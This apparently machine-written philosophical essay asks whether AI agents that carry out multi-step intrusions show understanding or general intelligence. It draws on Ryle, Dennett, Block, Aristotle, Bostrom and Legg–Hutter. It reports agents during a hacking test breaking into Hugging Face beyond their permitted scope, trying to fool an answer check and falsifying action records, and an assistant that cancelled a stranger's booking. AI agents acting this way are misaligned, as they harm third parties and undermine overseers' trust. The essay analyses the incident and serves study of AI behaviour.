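# Whether AI systems that carry out multi-step intrusions without judgment show general intelligence or only capability

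## What an intrusion is, and what counts as judgment

In July 2026, an AI agent taking part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and, a moment later, "We should continue." Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) quote the remark in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from records that OpenAI let them read. Around 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack while taking a test of hacking skill. Most were looking for information on how to fool a check on their answers, though as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

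People have drawn opposite conclusions from break-ins of this kind. Some argue that no system could carry out such a long and intricate attack without understanding what it was doing. Others argue that a system with general intelligence (roughly, the ability to handle many kinds of problems) would never have behaved so recklessly, so the attack shows only skill. To assess either argument, readers need some background on how intrusions work and how companies test AI systems' ability to carry them out, as well as a more precise definition of judgment than the everyday one.

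### A chain of dependent steps

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system. Some take a single step, as when a person guesses a password and reads someone's mail. A multi-step intrusion gains access through a series of steps, each using what the last one obtained.

The attacker first needs a way in. This is often a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and a method of using it is called an exploit. The first machine usually holds little of value, but it may hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. These give access to other machines, which hold other credentials, and the attacker moves from one machine to the next until it reaches the data or controls it wanted. The attack on Hugging Face followed this pattern, starting with login credentials that someone had left exposed online and reaching the company's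 private databases. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

Long attacks are hard to complete because each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker gets one try at each, with a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the attacker gets a second try at every step, with the same odds, the chance of success rises to 99 per cent at each step and about 90 per cent for the whole attack. Noticing a failure and trying again can therefore matter more than great skill at any one step. Hundreds of agents sharing their results get many tries, so a completed attack is weaker evidence that any single agent understood the whole than it would be if that agent had worked alone.

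### Agents, sandboxes and flags

*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an AI agent as software that works on its own to complete tasks that people set. Someone connects a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) to tools such as web search and gives it instructions. The agent then runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that runs commands on a computer. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next request. Most of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

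Developers who want to know whether a model can hack usually run it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. A common test is the capture-the-flag task, in which an agent has to retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data behind some defence. Submitting the flag proves, in principle, that the agent got through. The test in July was ExploitGym, a collection of such tasks. Each task had a scope, meaning the systems and methods that the agent was allowed to use. The agent could attack its target only through one specified vulnerability, and under the instructions, any other route would count as failure.

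This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, an agent can obtain a flag without breaking in. Within hours, the agents in July had worked out the formula that generated the flags. Second, according to Wijk and colleagues, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets could not be exploited through the permitted vulnerability.

Reinforcement learning may partly explain why an agent does not give up. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards some of the attempts, and the model is adjusted so that whatever earned reward becomes more likely. According to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an account in a Hungarian science magazine, OpenAI's training rewarded these models only for captured flags and taught them never to stop trying. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents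 in general to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that in some of those cases the agents look for ways to cheat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it for the July attack. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, though they repeat OpenAI's name for the main model involved, a "highly-persistent internal model".

Much of the evidence about what an agent took itself to be doing comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. This text may leave out some of what drives the behaviour, and a model could in principle write it for show. There is some reason to think the agents in the July case did not. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which removes one pressure to make the reasoning presentable. And although many of the agents tried to falsify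 the record of their actions, Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they tried to falsify their reasoning. The chain of thought is decent evidence of what a model had taken into account, but weaker evidence of why it acted. Much of the published reasoning is also paraphrased, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim snippets to be published.

### The parts of judgment

Judgment means foreseeing an action's consequences, anticipating detection and recognising whether the action is legitimate, and using all three to decide what to do. A system can fail at any one of these and still do the others well.

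A tenant drills into a wall to put up a shelf, with the landlord's permission, and hits a water pipe. He was entitled to drill and had nothing to hide, but he did not foresee the flood. The flood is a side effect, a consequence that plays no part in reaching the agent's goal. Side effects are easy to overlook because an agent can complete the task without considering them, just as the tenant can put up the shelf without checking for pipes.

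People can fail to anticipate detection even when they are doing nothing wrong. Someone planning a surprise party for a colleague might book the room in a calendar that the colleague reads every morning. The plan is harmless, but the planner has not thought about what the colleague will see. Anticipating detection is part of judgment because someone who expects others to find out and respond has a reason to stop that has nothing to do with ethics. An intruder who goes ahead when almost certain to be caught, and with almost nothing to gain, shows poor judgment as well as dishonesty.

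Legitimacy is whether a goal, or a means to it, is permitted by those entitled to permit it and is ethically acceptable. A new employee who eats a sandwich from the office fridge, believing that everything in there is for sharing, makes a mistake about legitimacy. He knows that the sandwich will be gone and that people can see him eating it, but he is wrong about whose it was. Permission counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. During the July attack, one agent proposed to email the owner of a dataset and first asked the other agents for their consent, which they had no standing to give. They refused. A legitimate goal can also be pursued by illegitimate means. Passing the test was a legitimate goal, but breaking into another company was not a legitimate way to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with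 the goals of their assigned tasks".

That description concerns conduct, which often doesn't show which part of judgment failed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* recounts a much smaller case, in which an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Removing the stranger was how the agent got its user a higher place, so it is hard to argue that it failed to foresee the stranger's loss. But it may not have registered that the place wasn't its to cancel, or it may have registered this and cancelled the place anyway. The booking record would look the same in both cases. Axios comments that an AI trained to pursue a goal does not automatically inherit human judgment about acceptable means, which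 is true under either explanation.

An agent can recognise a limit without being restrained by it, just as drivers who speed generally know the speed limit. Recognising a limit did not always restrain the agents in the July attack, nearly all of which ran on the same model. One wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. Another described it as malicious activity and decided to stay out. A third held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, citing the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that restraint of any kind was rare.

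A model can also stay within limits without recognising them. For the July test, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. A model behind such a filter would have looked well behaved whether or not it recognised any limit, so good conduct is as poor a guide as bad conduct to whether a model recognises limits.

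### Two inferences and three explanations

The inference from skill to understanding goes like this:

1. AI systems have completed multi-step intrusions into real organisations.
2. A system can complete a multi-step intrusion only if it understands what it is doing.
3. Therefore these AI systems understand what they are doing.

The inference from recklessness starts from the same events:

4. AI systems have carried out intrusions without judgment.
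5. A system without judgment is not generally intelligent, however skilled it is.
6. Therefore these AI systems are not generally intelligent.

The two conclusions are compatible. A system might understand its own actions and still fall short of general intelligence, and both arguments might also fail.

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the argument from skill depends on premise 2, particularly the words "what it is doing". An attacker can understand how the steps fit together, for example that this credential opens that machine. It can also understand that the steps amount to a break-in at a company that has not agreed to one. Finishing the chain is fairly good evidence of the first, technical kind of understanding, but much less clearly evidence of the second, which judgment needs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley,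 told Tuquero that the attack was in essence "no different from a chess program beating me at chess". A chess program can plan a long way ahead without any idea that it has an opponent who minds losing. The comparison shows that premise 2 needs an argument, but it does not show that the premise is false, because chess programs, unlike the system in this attack, do not write that their next move is against the rules and then play it.

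The argument from recklessness does not distinguish between two failures of judgment. Because judgment includes letting recognition guide action, premise 4 is true both of a system that recognises nothing and of one that recognises everything and carries on regardless. Premise 5 is far easier to believe about the first, since we do not usually consider a burglar unintelligent for knowingly stealing. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore has to say which failure they mean and show that it occurred.

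Three explanations of a reckless intrusion are in circulation. Mistaken setting: the system believed that the target was simulated. Unforeseen effects: the system did not represent the harm it would do. Recognition without restraint: the system knew that the act was harmful or unauthorised and went ahead. ("Believed" and "knew" are shorthand here for what the system's text and behaviour fit. Whether a language model believes or knows anything in a fuller sense is part of the dispute over premise 2.)

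If the mistaken setting explanation is right, the system may have had sound judgment and applied it to false facts, like an actor who fires a loaded gun he took for a prop, and premise 4 is in doubt. Unforeseen effects would most strongly support the inference from recklessness, since most people would count foresight as part of intelligence. Recognition without restraint makes premise 5 much harder to defend. It also gives some support to conclusion 3, although that support comes from what the system wrote and not from how well it hacked.

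These explanations may not cover every case. A system could know that its target was real, foresee the effects, and still not register that it lacked permission, like the man with the sandwich. Early coverage tended to describe the July attack this way. Fortune (2026) wrote that month, "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Four weeks later Wijk and colleagues, who had the chains of thought, reported that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and that they had seen no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Their check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and an AI model did the sorting, but it is still strong evidence against the early account of this incident.

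If the agents did recognise the limit, something outweighed it. Maarten Sap, also of Carnegie Mellon, suggested to Tuquero that developers train models to follow users' instructions, which sometimes conflict with other things we expect of the models, such as not hacking into systems. That explains the fitness class case fairly well, but it explains the July attack less well, because the agents' instructions in that attack ruled out the route they took.

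## Philosophical arguments on whether skill implies understanding

The inference from skill to understanding rests on the premise that a system can complete a multi-step intrusion only if it understands what it is doing. Philosophers debated similar premises long before machines could carry out intrusions, usually using craftsmen, chess players and insects as examples. Their arguments partly support the premise. A long intrusion through an unfamiliar network is good evidence that the system represents how the network will respond, but poor evidence that it represents the harm it does to others. It also leaves open whether a system that recognises the harm must care about it.

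### Skill as a kind of understanding

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that skill was itself a form of intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he criticized philosophers who assume that "intelligence equates with the contemplation of propositions", as if a skilled person first consulted truths about the task and then applied them. He argued that this leads to a regress, because consulting a truth is also something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent consultation first, that consultation would need another, and nobody would ever start. Some acts must therefore be intelligent without prior consultation, and knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true.

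Reliable performance can be habit rather than skill. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that each habitual performance copies the one before, while a skilled person keeps adjusting. His example was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in high wind and darkness, who tests his footholds and stays ready for emergencies. Ryle held that walking in this way is what thinking about one's steps amounts to, so he saw no need for a hidden act of understanding behind it.

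An agent might try a stolen credential, read the refusal, work out that the credential belongs to a different service and try it there. By Ryle's standard, this agent understands something about the network, and there is nothing further to look for. But it understands only what the skill covers, just as a mountaineer's footwork is no evidence about whether he knows he is trespassing.

Philosophers still dispute Ryle's distinction. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address that reuses Ryle's title, questioned whether these are two types of knowledge. The answer matters little for intrusions. If knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths about it, then an agent that knows how to break into a network knows truths about that network, which makes it even easier to infer technical understanding from skill.

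Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle, was more sceptical. His phrase "competence without comprehension" means doing something well without understanding why it works. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, called comprehension "almost always optional, not necessary", and advised people who study animals to assume that animals lack human-level comprehension until the evidence forces them to conclude otherwise. His main model was natural selection, which produces wings without understanding flight. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, credited the mathematician Alan Turing with the similar insight that a machine can do sums perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

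Dennett often illustrated the point with a digger wasp called Sphex. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in, which showed that her apparent prudence was a fixed routine.

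*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw the inspection repeated forty times in one colony, but wasps from another colony of the same species began to take the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Two American naturalists, the Peckhams, later saw an American Sphex do the same. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer whose version Dennett quoted, left out the wasps that changed their behavior, although the Peckhams' result appears in the same paragraph as the story in the book Keijzer thinks he used. Fabre's first colony gave a whole group of insects a reputation for stupidity that lasted a century, which is a reason to be cautious about judging AI agents from one foolish incident. The more flexible wasps learned to skip the inspection, but that doesn't show they knew what it was for.

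The wasp is still useful as a test. Dennett pointed out in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that we convince ourselves that an agent is intelligent by considering what it would have done if things had been different. If a company changed a password halfway through an intrusion, an agent like Fabre's first wasps would keep submitting the old one. An agent that looked for another credential would be doing better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been of this second kind, since they turned to other routes when the permitted vulnerability did not work.

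Passing one such test does not settle whether a system comprehends, and Dennett doubted that the question has a yes-or-no answer. Big Think quotes him as saying there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found". A small child who says that her father is a doctor half understands her own sentence, and adults often understand theirs little better. If he is right, anyone who defends the premise has to say how much understanding a long intrusion takes, and of what. Dennett expected machines to become more competent but not to comprehend any time soon, because he thought they lacked the necessary autonomy and social practices, according to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*. His forecast was about the computers of 2017, and it carries less weight against agents that work alone for millions of tokens.

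### Performances that mislead

Ned Block went further than Dennett and argued that no behaviour, however good, guarantees intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, and store the list in a simple machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence until the hour ends. The machine would converse sensibly about anything, yet Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it.

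The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument even if the machine only has to be logically possible, and holds that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

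If Block was right about the concept, success at intrusion does not by definition imply understanding, since a table of every possible intrusion would succeed too. But people who infer understanding from skill are usually talking about real machines, and a real machine cannot hold the table. If a network could return any of a thousand results at each of a hundred steps, the table would need 10<sup>300</sup> entries, and someone would have had to think of the right move for each. Nobody had prepared a list of moves for Hugging Face's internal systems. An agent that finds its way through a network nobody described to it in advance must be working out at least some of its moves as it goes. Block did not object to crediting machines of that kind with intelligence. He wrote that if people equip a machine with general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits is its own.

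Another of Block's examples is harder to dismiss. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that a performance misleads us to the degree that it echoes somebody else's intelligence. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including accounts of past break-ins, so part of an agent's skill surely echoes the people who wrote them. Jones, however, has a grandmaster looking at the same position he has to play. An agent inside an unfamiliar network has only what it learned from other cases, and somebody or something has to adapt those lessons to the machine in front of it. The more an intrusion depends on that adaptation rather than on standard moves, such as trying a default password, the less the comparison with Jones explains.

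### What a plan has to represent

The best argument that skill implies understanding starts from the fact that long plans meet surprises. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and at each step the network could be set up in any of four ways, each requiring a different move. An attacker that follows a fixed script has one chance in 4<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million, of succeeding. A system that regularly gets through such networks must be using information about how they respond. Dennett made the same argument about making a midnight snack. Anyone who manages it must use the information that the beer, once poured, is no longer in the bottle, even if they never consciously think about it, because otherwise their success would be "sheer luck or magic".

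Using information about responses is not quite the same as predicting them, though. If the attacker can try all four moves at each step and see which one works, forty tries are enough for the whole attack, and it need not predict anything. Dennett called creatures that learn in this way Skinnerian, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. They act first and repeat whatever paid off. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its options on an internal model and discards the bad ones before they can hurt it. (Dennett meant these as caricatures, with many real animals somewhere in between.)

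A completed intrusion is therefore stronger evidence of an internal model when the attacker made few mistakes and mistakes had serious consequences. A failed login can lock an account, and a botched command can crash the machine that holds the next credential. An attacker that succeeds under these conditions with few failures has almost certainly predicted and avoided some others. The argument is good once it allows for the extra tries that the July agents gained by pooling their results. An agent that repeatedly gets through unfamiliar networks where mistakes are hard to recover from has a model of how its targets respond, which can reasonably be called a kind of understanding.

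The same essay by Dennett also illustrates the argument's limit. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers build a successor that deduces the side effects of its actions. The successor establishes that the colour of the walls will not change, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how many times the wagon's wheels will turn. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and the bomb explodes while the robot is listing the thousands it means to ignore.

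Every action has far more effects than any agent can consider, so a planner has to choose which ones to consider. Designers would discard robots that overlooked bombs, because those robots would keep losing their batteries. Selecting for success therefore favours robots that attend to effects that help or threaten the goal. But suppose the wagon had carried a neighbour's battery instead of a bomb, and that battery had fallen off and broken on the way out. R1 would still have rescued its own battery and passed all its designers' tests of skill. Its success would not show whether it had foreseen the neighbour's loss.

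Skill at intrusion is strong evidence that an AI agent foresees effects that bear on its goal, but almost no evidence that it foresees side effects. To succeed, the agent has to represent what a credential opens and which alarms would cut off its access. But if it disables a backup service to free some memory, and the company later loses a week of records, the plan works just as well whether or not the agent considered the records. Similarly, detection matters to the plan only if it happens in time to stop the attack. An alarm at step six could do that, whereas an investigator who reads the logs a week later changes nothing for an agent whose task ended when it submitted a flag. An agent could therefore be very good at getting past a firewall and pay no attention to whether anyone would eventually find out.

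Sometimes the harm is a means to the goal rather than a side effect. The AI assistant that cancelled a stranger's place in a fitness class had to represent the cancellation, because it was a step in the plan, but it did not have to represent it as a loss to somebody. A planner can treat a booking as one more obstacle, much as a chess program treats a bishop. A system trained on so much human writing would probably recognize the loss, since people often write about someone taking their place in a queue. But R1 also had the fact it needed and failed to use it. A model may likewise contain ample information about the harm that intrusions do and not use it when it acts. Success at the task cannot rule this out, so excluding unforeseen effects as an explanation requires other evidence, such as what the agent wrote while it worked.

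### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished planning well from judging well in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness, as he defined it, is the ability to find and carry out whatever achieves a chosen goal. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings, and he held that nobody can have it without being good. It requires cleverness, because a person who wants the right things but cannot work out how to get them is not practically wise. But a person can be clever without being practically wise, and Aristotle even allowed that a clever bad man has, in one sense, deliberated correctly, since his calculation gets him what he wanted, although what he gets is a great evil.

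A break-in that reaches its target database clearly shows cleverness, but on Aristotle's account one can't infer wisdom from cleverness, or a lack of cleverness from a lack of wisdom. If "general intelligence" meant practical wisdom, a system's recklessness would show that it lacks general intelligence. But every competent embezzler would then lack it too, which few people who make this argument seem to want.

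Aristotle also noticed that deliberate mistakes count differently for skill and for practical wisdom. A potter who makes a crooked pot on purpose is a better potter than one who cannot help it, but with practical wisdom, erring on purpose is worse. One agent wrote that the Hugging Face attack was outside its scope and then carried on, so it seems to have erred on purpose. Its remark is slight evidence that it understood the situation, but it also makes the error count more against its wisdom than if it had acted in ignorance.

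Aristotle wrote that practical wisdom issues commands, whereas understanding "only judges". Judging soundly what ought to be done, for instance when hearing about someone else's problem, is a different accomplishment from doing it. A system that recognizes it should stop but continues anyway seems to have something close to understanding in this sense.

However, Aristotle also thought that young men become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. He wrote that they have no conviction about matters that depend on experience and "merely use the proper language". There is some reason to suspect the same of a language model, which has read many sentences about what is and is not authorised and may simply produce another. The words would be more than proper language if they affected what the agent did next. In the July attack they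 occasionally did, as when an agent called the operation malicious and stayed out of it.

### Whether intelligence limits an agent's goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, separated ability from aim much as Aristotle did, but without the ethics. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he defended the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The main reason to believe the thesis is that prediction and planning work the same way whatever they are for. Route-finding software, for example, works as well for a getaway driver as for an ambulance driver. The thesis includes the word "nearly" because a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system whose final goal was to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long.

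Some moral realists, who think moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those facts, as it would the facts of chemistry, and then act on them. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Even if moral facts exist and would move everyone who fully grasped them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

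Another objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that some desires are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If intelligence rules out such desires, it places some limit on the goals an intelligent system can have. Bostrom could accept that the man is irrational and still reply that he might be very good at planning. A realist may feel, with some justification, that Bostrom has won by choosing his definition. Whether "intelligence" should cover more than planning is partly a question for the people who devise formal measures of it. But Bostrom's worry is that a system could plan extremely well for a bad end, and that remains possible whether or not we call the system intelligent.

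The thesis weakens the inference from an intruding system's recklessness to a lack of intelligence, but only where the failure concerns legitimacy. A system can plan excellently and still ignore permission because its goal gives permission no weight. The thesis does not account for a failure to foresee detection or other consequences that would defeat the system's own goal, because that is a failure of prediction. The July agents put great effort into fooling a check that OpenAI had apparently never installed. This mistake about means counts slightly against their intelligence even by Bostrom's definition, though clever people also act on false beliefs. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not show that these agents had a goal to which permission was irrelevant.

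### Whether a sincere moral judgment must motivate

Philosophers have long disputed the realist's second step, from moral knowledge to action. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, while externalists hold that the motivation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate desire to do what is right, and may be missing. If internalism is true, a system that declares an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it has not fully judged the act to be wrong. If externalism is true, the system may fully understand that the act is wrong despite lacking that motivation.

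David Brink defended externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) with the figure of the amoralist, who accepts that morality requires something of him and asks why he should care. Brink's point was that we can imagine such a person, and that we take his question seriously. A theory on which he is impossible by definition does not answer him. (Some philosophers offer psychopaths as living examples, though it is disputed how well psychopaths grasp moral concepts.)

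Michael Smith replied for the internalists in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his fairly mild version of internalism, a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, so weakness of will and depression can break the link between judgment and motivation. Smith thought that the amoralist uses moral words without quite making moral judgments. He compared the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who wears a device that lets her feel, through her skin, what colour things are. She applies colour words as reliably as anyone, but whether she has fully mastered the concept of red is disputed, and her reliability does not settle it. Similarly, a language model might sort authorised acts from unauthorised ones almost without error, and an internalist could still ask whether it had the concept of a wrong act or only a reliable way of applying the label.

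Smith also argued from changes of mind. If someone convinces a good person that she ought to vote for a different party, her motivation normally follows her new opinion. An externalist has to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith found that desire unattractive, almost a fetish, because good people care directly about honesty and their friends' welfare, and not only about doing whatever is right. Externalists answer that a good person can care about both, and that we would hope to find a general wish to do right in somebody who suspects that her moral views are mistaken. This seems a fair answer, and the dispute remains open.

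Internalism has limited direct bearing on the July attack, because it is a claim about moral judgments and the agent that called the attack out of scope was making a judgment about instructions. An anthropologist can know what a community forbids without feeling bound by those rules. The same agent then wrote, "We should continue." If "should" expressed its verdict on what to do, then its conduct matched its verdict, and Smith's theory gives no reason to doubt that it meant either sentence. The model behind the attack was also not a complete amoralist, because recognizing a problem did sometimes hold an agent back.

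A harder case would be a system that writes that an intrusion is wrong and that it ought to stop, then continues without any sign of conflict. Brink could say that it understands and does not care. Smith would have to say that it has failed to make a real moral judgment or that it is practically irrational. Smith's verdict is not enough to support the inference from recklessness to a lack of general intelligence, though people who draw that inference might welcome it. A depressed man who sees that he ought to visit a sick friend but feels no inclination to go is practically irrational in Smith's sense, and nobody concludes that he has lost his general intelligence.

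## What definitions of general intelligence say about judgment

Anyone who concludes from reckless intrusions that AI systems lack general intelligence needs a definition of general intelligence that a reckless system does not meet. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, gave one of the oldest definitions. He wrote that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is "judgement, otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", by which he meant the good sense to adapt to circumstances. His test had children count coins, for example, without asking who owned them. A system could have this kind of judgment and still be reckless about other people's property.

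In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions by psychologists, starting with Binet's, had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition and most later ones, poor foresight can count against a system's intelligence, but ignoring whether it has permission counts only if permission is part of the task.

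### A score across all environments

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Their formula for the agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far.
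- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect, on average, in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
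- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in E. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. They gave simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the Occam's razor justification but endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments. Different weights would change the scores, but judgment would still affect the scores only through the rewards.

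Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, but we can still reason about what raises or lowers it. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A program that could only break into networks would also score low, however good it was at that.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of foresight with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn. The reward for sliding is sixteen times the reward for resting on the same turn, and all rewards halve each turn to keep the total below 1. An agent that considers only its next reward never climbs. One that looks two turns ahead keeps climbing and collects more than five times as much in total.

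Poor judgment about detection or permission lowers an agent's reward only in some cases. Suppose an agent cannot complete a task by the permitted route. It can report the problem, for a reward of 0.2, or break into another company and take the answer, for a reward of 0.8. If guards catch 90 per cent of intruders before they can submit an answer, and those intruders get nothing, the average reward for breaking in is only 0.08. An agent that fails to anticipate the guards will break in anyway and get 0.12 less on average than if it had reported the problem. But if the guards only read the logs after the task has ended, breaking in earns the full 0.8, and the same lack of foresight does not reduce the agent's reward.

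Without the guards, if the tester gives no reward for answers taken without permission, an agent that ignores permission gets 0 and would have scored higher by reporting the problem. If the tester rewards any correct answer, still without guards, this agent gets 0.8 and a scrupulous one gets 0.2. In that environment, restraint lowers an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Ignoring permission raises an agent's score in some of the environments in E and lowers it in others. The penalty is probably small, because environments with longer descriptions get less weight, and an environment where reward depends on permission usually takes longer to describe than one that is otherwise the same. If the extra rule takes ten bits, the environment gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. An agent with the highest possible score would learn from its rewards whether permission mattered, and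 would respect it where doing so increased its reward. It would need to be able to recognise a rule, but not to care about it.

In this framework, the reward is a signal that the agent receives, so what OpenAI wanted from its agents in July is part of their environment only if it reached them as reward. If the reward were instead defined as whatever OpenAI wanted, the attack on Hugging Face would score badly. That score would still not support inferring a lack of general intelligence from the agents' recklessness, because it would show that they had the wrong goal rather than that they were bad at achieving goals.

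Legg and Hutter also warn against judging intelligence from a single outcome. They imagine a man who points to a series of $10 notes and asks of each, "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, yes is plainly the sensible answer, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in round thirteen. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. By the same reasoning, the July agents' struggle to fool a nonexistent check counts against their intelligence only if they had good reason to doubt that the check existed. Nor would attacking a real company count against a system's intelligence if the system had good evidence that the company was simulated.

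### Learning, breadth and paid work

François Chollet, an AI researcher, separated intelligence from success more sharply. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and learn to break into hospital networks equally well, one after ten practice networks and the other after ten thousand. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, regardless of whether either should be breaking into hospital networks.

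Chollet's definition does not include judgment, although judgment could be one of the skills a system acquires. One could measure how many corrections an agent needs before it reliably stays within scope. The definition also weakens the inference from skill to understanding, because Chollet held that unlimited practice can produce great skill with little intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

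Chollet helped design a test in the same spirit. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments that an agent must explore. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists four components: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out what to aim for, and planning. The test therefore requires foresight, at least about the course of the game, but does not involve permission.

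Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) is a framework for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. It grades systems on performance and generality. According to the paper's definitions, quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. Performance has six levels, from no AI to superhuman. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a system at the second-highest level has to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

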